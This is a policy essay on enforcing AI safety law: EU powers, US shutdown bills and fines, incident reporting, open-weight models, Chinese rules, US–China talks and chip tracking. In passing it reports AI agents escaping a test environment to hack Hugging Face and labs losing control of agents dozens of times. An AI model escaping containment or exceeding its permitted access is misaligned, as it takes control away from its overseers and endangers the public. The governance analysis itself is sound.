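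The AI Office also has stronger tools than any American state. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order corrections, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the office can evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. Losing the European market for a month could hurt a company with many customers there more than a fine would.

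The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would require large developers to hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year. The auditor would judge whether the company's safety measures were adequate and whether it had followed them. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* puts the penalty at $1 million per violation and reports industry objections to the "aggressive auditing regime".

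### Are the fines large enough?

The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill that would let officials order a shutdown, would set fines of up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Rep. Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

A company at the bill's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue earns about $1.4 million a day. If it defied an order to shut down completely, it would keep that $1.4 million but owe up to $20 million, so it would do better to obey. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its annualized revenue was over $47 billion, or about $129 million a day. At that rate, it would earn enough to pay the $20 million in less than four hours.

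Revenue overstates what a company gains by disobeying, because shutting down its model would also save the cost of running it. If running the model costs 60 cents of every dollar of revenue, Anthropic would lose about $52 million a day by obeying, still more than twice the fine. The fine would exceed the loss only if Anthropic kept less than about 16 cents of each dollar.

If officials instead suspended only one feature that brings in 5% of Anthropic's revenue, obeying would cost at most $6.4 million a day, less than a third of the fine. The fine can therefore enforce a narrow order against even the largest developers, which gives officials another reason to start with narrow orders.

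To enforce a full shutdown, the government would need a means of enforcement that stays effective as the company grows. A court could order the company to comply, and executives who defied the court would risk jail. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would make wilful violations a crime, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. It would also set civil fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

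The smaller fine in Lieu's bill is a stronger deterrent than it first appears because it accrues daily. A violation that lasts a year could cost $730 million. If a company saved $50 million a year by neglecting its shutoff controls, and inspectors caught one such company in four, the average fine would be about $183 million, so neglect would lose money on average, even for Anthropic. This holds only if the fine runs from the first day of the violation and officials ask for the maximum. If the fine starts only when officials notify the company, the company can wait for the notice, fix the problem that week, and pay very little.

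The table converts several fines into the time each company would take to earn the money.

| Maximum fine | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $47 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation ($1 million) | 18 hours | 11 minutes |
| Kill Switch Act, one day of an ordinary violation ($2 million) | 35 hours | 22 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for one day ($10 million) | 7 days | 2 hours |
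| Kill Switch Act, one day of defying an order ($20 million) | 15 days | 4 hours |
| EU rules (3% of turnover or €15 million) | At least 11 days | 11 days |

The European fine is the only one in the table that rises as a company grows. It is based on revenue in the previous financial year, so a fast-growing company would pay less than 11 days of its current revenue. The American bills could adopt the same percentage with few other changes.

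A fixed fine also goes out of date quickly. An earlier Senate bill proposed a minimum fine of $1 million a day, which Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* judged high enough to hurt even the largest companies. A year of that fine comes to $365 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the May rate.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

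Most evidence of a breach still comes from the company or its staff. If reporting an incident would cost $5 million in lawsuits and lost customers, a $1 million fine for hiding it won't persuade a company that cares only about money to report it, even if officials are certain to discover the incident. A European fine of 3% on revenue of $47 billion would be $1.4 billion, so a 0.4% chance of detection would be enough to make hiding the incident more expensive, on average, than reporting it.

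Governments can also make reporting less risky for companies. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous totals. This should encourage companies to report, but makes it harder for other developers to learn which mistakes to avoid. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by publishing what went wrong without using it to assign blame, and California could do something similar for incidents that caused no harm.

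Honest companies may currently be learning that what they investigate and disclose can be used against them. In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, California cites the more than 80 times that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents during testing, as well as OpenAI's research on how hard its models are becoming to supervise. A rival that had investigated less would have given the state less evidence to cite. Courts can't ignore a company's admissions, but a law could set much lower fines for incidents that a company reports promptly and much higher fines for those it conceals.

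Whistleblowers help most when a company doesn't want to know about a problem or admit it. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law's disclosure rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what they have done about the complaint.

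The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who maintains the training software and notices a dangerous fault may not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. Another California law protects any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a violation of the law, but the engineer could still be unprotected if the fault is dangerous but legal. The California report recommends covering contractors and former employees, which would close part of the gap.

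According to Mätzler, the EU has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a way for companies that build on somebody else's model to report problems with it. These companies are a promising source of reports because they see the model fail in real use and don't work for its developer.

### What governments have enforced so far

The EU's AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them. Mätzler dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. A company can be slow to answer, but it risks a fine if its answer is false or misleading.

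The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three breaches are a harder test. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the AI Office was questioning both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies, given its exemption for research and testing. The argument for applying it is that Article 55 requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. The incidents could then count as a failure of risk assessment, even though no customer was using the models.

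Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

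The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). A group of state attorneys general had already demanded information from OpenAI in August.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also points to the reports it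 has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

Bonta's two claims rest on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53. Older laws like these can cover incidents that legislators didn't anticipate, but like any broad standard, they are much less specific about what a developer has to do.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The total would depend far more on how a court counts violations than on that amount. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which a company that earns $50 billion a year makes in about four minutes. If it instead counted each person reached by a misleading statement,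 a million people would bring the total for both defendants to $5 billion.

A court order against OpenAI could matter more than any money California wins. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the judge to make OpenAI install monitoring and test its models in secure environments. That would amount to a mandate for one company that a judge would enforce. It could also give legislators a tested set of requirements to apply to other companies. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

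None of these inquiries had produced a reported fine by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this size, so the lack of fines is weak evidence about whether officials will act. Officials also need expertise. Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), and the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser.

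Officials in both places also have reasons to hold back. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a fine could start a trade dispute. AI investment has helped move California's budget from deficit to surplus, and the Los Angeles Times reports that about half of this year's $366 billion in venture funding is linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta still sued one of the two companies. Officials will be under much more pressure to back down if they have to threaten a full shutdown rather than a fine of a few minutes' revenue.

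## Can one rule reach every country and openly released models?

A government can enforce a fine only against a company within its reach, which may not include foreign developers. A shutoff order works only if the company still controls its model, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes the model's weights.

### Models that nobody can recall

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer can't cut off their access or see what they do. Users choose the harness, so they decide which operating limits to set, if any. They can also train the model further, which may remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

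If outsiders had used an openly released model for the July attack on Hugging Face, an emergency order to the model's developer would have achieved nothing, because the developer would not have been running it. Officials would have had to find the computers running the model.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be larger or smaller. But if the gap holds, a rule that restrains only closed models delays a dangerous ability by about four months. That is long enough to fix many of the software flaws a new model can find, if people start at once. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 15 days for reporting an incident, which would use up an eighth of that time.

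Publishing a model's weights also has benefits. Outside researchers can study the model, and customers don't depend on one supplier. Critics of the kill switch bills fear that officials could switch models off for political reasons, and no official can do that to a published model. A ban on publishing weights would remove that protection.

A mandate has the most influence over the decision to publish a model, because the developer can't reverse it. A law could require outside testing first. The testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and train it further on dangerous tasks, since some users will do the same. The law could also require developers to offer a model through their own service for four months before publishing it, so that problems appear while the developer can still turn it off. That might stretch the gap to eight months, but only if foreign developers waited too.

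After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still regulate the services that host or run the model. If it orders a website to remove the weights, casual users lose easy access, though people who already have copies can pass them on. Cloud companies that run the model for customers can suspend accounts, keep logs and cut off computing power, so a law could give them the shutoff and reporting duties that the developer can no longer perform.

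Governments can also restrict which AI their own organisations use. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how Chinese technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in early 2026. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators couldn't recall software that anyone could download, so they restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. The restrictions protected the organisations that obeyed them but didn't cover private users.

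Rules could also target large computing clusters, because training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, put the cost of the computing to train many frontier systems at around $100 million, while a single use might cost a few cents. A rule about large clusters can therefore reach the few companies able to train new frontier models, but it misses most people who might misuse an existing one. If a server with eight chips could run 50 agents, the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's improvised message board would have needed only 192 chips, and a threshold low enough to cover a cluster of that size would also cover many universities.

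### What China requires

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of the leading open-weight models, so a rule that applies only in the United States or Europe misses much of the problem. China has its own safety rules, which Zhang and colleagues review.

| Document | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures for generative AI services, August 2023 | Yes | Providers of public services that could sway opinion or mobilise people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release |
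| Basic security requirements, April 2025 | Recommended standard | Tests for 31 kinds of risk, and a way to respond quickly to emergencies |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, updated September 2025 | No | Attention to risks that include weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control |
| Emergency response guidelines, updated September 2025 | No | Continuous monitoring, and plans for four levels of incident |

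China thus already requires an assessment before release, which no American law in force does. But the assessment mainly concerns other dangers. A model has to uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights, and most of the 31 risks are of the same kind. A 2024 draft of the standard also mentioned malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that copies itself. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to build on that draft and add tests for catastrophic risks.

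Seventeen companies signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024, and five more signed an updated version in July 2025. But Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but hasn't released the results.

Zhang and colleagues propose that Chinese regulators approve a model only if its developer has a frontier safety policy and the model has passed tests for dangerous capabilities. At a minimum, the policy would name several capability thresholds above the current model's level and the safeguards for each. This looks practical because regulators can already withhold approval, so they would need more tests but no new agency.

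The proposal would still leave gaps. Registration covers services offered to the public, so it probably wouldn't cover an internal test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. Zhang and colleagues also cite an article, with co-authors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open-source work as a prominent feature of Chinese regulation. If those exemptions also applied to the new tests, the models that other countries have most reason to worry about could go untested.

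### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the name President Trump prefers.

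The channel could help in an incident like July's. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would reassure the other. A phone call would help only if the caller could say whose agents they were and show that somebody was stopping them. The channel therefore depends on domestic rules about logs, incident reporting and shutoff controls. The September statements also do not specify what counts as an incident or who would answer the call.

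After Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. He also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A drone that picks its own target would break the broad version but perhaps not the narrow one. The Pentagon's directive allows such drones.

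VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua did report that Xi told Trump the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions people must make.

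The dialogue has produced a promised channel and an unwritten understanding, neither of which restricts what a company may build. More may follow when the leaders meet in Miami in mid-December, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent describes America's technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, a view that gives Washington little reason to trade that lead for a treaty.

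### A club of AI powers

Emery-Xu and colleagues think any international regime may have to start from something more modest than a treaty that limits everyone. They call it NPT+, after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it has three parts:

- A few powers keep the most advanced AI and stop it from spreading, for example through export controls.
- Those powers agree on norms for using it.
- Other countries get compensation, such as access to the systems through an online service.

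Similarly, under the nuclear treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to develop them and accept inspections, and in return they get help with civilian nuclear energy.

Emery-Xu and colleagues favor this model partly because they see faults in the alternatives. Professional norms are too weak when breaking them could bring a fortune or a military advantage. National standards can govern how people use AI, but a country can gain by cutting corners on safety when developing it. Inspecting every country's laboratories, including those of the great powers, would address more risks, but the researchers found no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no substitute.

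The treaty banning biological weapons is a doubtful example of this, because its signatories had nuclear weapons as a better deterrent and included no means of verification. The Soviet Union violated it anyway. The United States kept to a treaty limiting missile defences while the technology was ineffective and withdrew once the defences began to look viable.

A non-proliferation regime requires less of the great powers. They keep their lead, and tracking goods that cross borders is less intrusive than inspecting activity inside a country. Cheating also matters less, because the tenth state to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first. Some controls, such as US restrictions on chip sales, don't need other countries' consent.

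Such regimes tend to weaken over time. Excluded countries resent the restrictions, companies want to sell to them, and great powers overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, a looser arrangement replaced the West's strict system of export controls.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in several ways. Unlike enriched uranium, a model can be downloaded. If one member of the club let a company publish the weights of its best model, every country would have it within hours, so NPT+ would need to ban publishing the most capable models. Chips are also useful throughout the economy, so restricting them could harm excluded countries much more than giving up warheads does. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, extra warheads added little, which helped them agree to reductions. More capable AI, by contrast, may keep bringing large advantages.

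That last difference matters because the regime leaves its members free to take risks. As an invented example, suppose each capable developer has a 2% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. With 20 developers, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 33%, and with four it is about 8%. If the risk never falls, the four have a 55% chance of causing at least one within ten years. If each developer's risk halves every year as its methods improve, that chance is about 15%. The example illustrates why Emery-Xu and colleagues expect non-proliferation to work best if the incentive to take risks declines. They think it is too early to say whether non-proliferation, intrusive verification or a single international monopoly on advanced AI would be most feasible.

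AI is easier to control than nuclear technology in at least one respect. Companies lead its development, and even countries with no advanced AI of their own can fine a company that wants to do business there. The supply of advanced chips is also concentrated, since every maker of the most advanced chips needs machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

### Chips that report their location

Export controls on chips are hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

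According to TechSpot, the chip would exchange messages with a server over a secure connection, and the server would use the reply time to estimate how far away the chip is. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there to a Singapore server would take at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler could make the chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem closer, because the signal can't travel any faster.

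The smuggler could still cheat by copying the chip's secret key and having another computer in Singapore answer for it. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* criticized an earlier draft of the bill for not specifying what would happen if somebody broke into the protected part of the chip or faked its signals. A smuggler might also keep the chip offline. Officials would then know it was missing but not where it was.

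The basic technology for tracking AI chips exists. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the chips in its own data centres, and the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100 chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

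Nvidia has since decided to require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate chips for government audits. That makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, although locating cooperative customers' chips is easier than catching smugglers. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed.

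Location data wouldn't prevent a Chinese company from renting chips in a third country. The Commerce Department began to restrict such rentals in November, and another bill in the same package would go further. Tracking also wouldn't cover chips that China makes itself. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, but every year of progress would weaken America's control.

The bill would only cover locating chips. Foster plans to propose a stronger measure in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Operators of advanced chips would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. If licences expired every month, a government could stop a data centre by refusing to renew them.

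This could enforce a shutdown abroad without anyone at the site cooperating, and it could stop a published model if officials knew which chips were running it. But unless the chip could also identify the model, a refusal would stop a hospital's software along with the dangerous agents on the same machines. Chips already in use might lack the mechanism, and an owner with something to hide would not install it.

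The power to disable chips is also more dangerous than the power to find them. Whoever controlled the licences could shut down another country's data centres in a trade dispute, and a hacker who stole the signing key could do the same. CSIS warned that even the milder bill could erode foreign customers' trust in American chips, which would send them to other suppliers and reduce the number of chips the system covers. Governments could lower the risk by requiring several countries to approve any refusal of a licence, but the United States would then have to share control. Tracking is ready enough to try, but remote disabling should not be built into chips until it is settled who would hold the keys.

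### Which rules can work alone

A rule can be useful without a global agreement if each developer that follows it makes its own systems safer. Suppose ten developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and a rule cuts that to 0.5%. If all ten comply, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If one doesn't comply, it falls to 0.065, which is still 90% of the benefit. But if a rule is meant to keep everyone from having a certain dangerous ability, one capable developer that doesn't comply can remove nearly all the benefit.

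| Rule | What it achieves without a global agreement | What fails if one capable developer stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded objectives | Makes the systems that have them safer | The hope that no unrestrained system exists anywhere |
| Operating limits | Reduces harm from each compliant company's agents | Protection from the outsider's agents |
| Shutoff capability | Lets each developer stop its own accidents | Any attempt to stop a technology everywhere |
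| Outside testing before release | Keeps untested products out of a country's market | Control over weights that the outsider publishes |
| Incident reporting | Helps officials and other developers learn from mistakes | Warnings about the outsider's own incidents |

Rules requiring shutoff capability and incident reporting are weakened least when some countries don't adopt them, because developers who comply give up little of their lead. A rule requiring bounded objectives is weakened most if those objectives reduce performance.

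A government with a large market can also spread a rule without a treaty. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that the United States influences aviation safety worldwide by refusing entry to airlines that don't meet its standards. The European Union can similarly restrict access for AI models that break its rules, so a Chinese or American company that wants European customers has a reason to comply. Restricting access gives governments no leverage over a developer that sells only in its own country, or over an anonymous group that releases model weights for free.

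A long pause in training is the hardest rule to apply alone. If one capable developer keeps training and then publishes its model, everybody gets the technology the pause was meant to delay. A pause of a few days to fix a known fault doesn't have this problem, because it sets the developer back little and makes its own systems safer whatever its rivals do.
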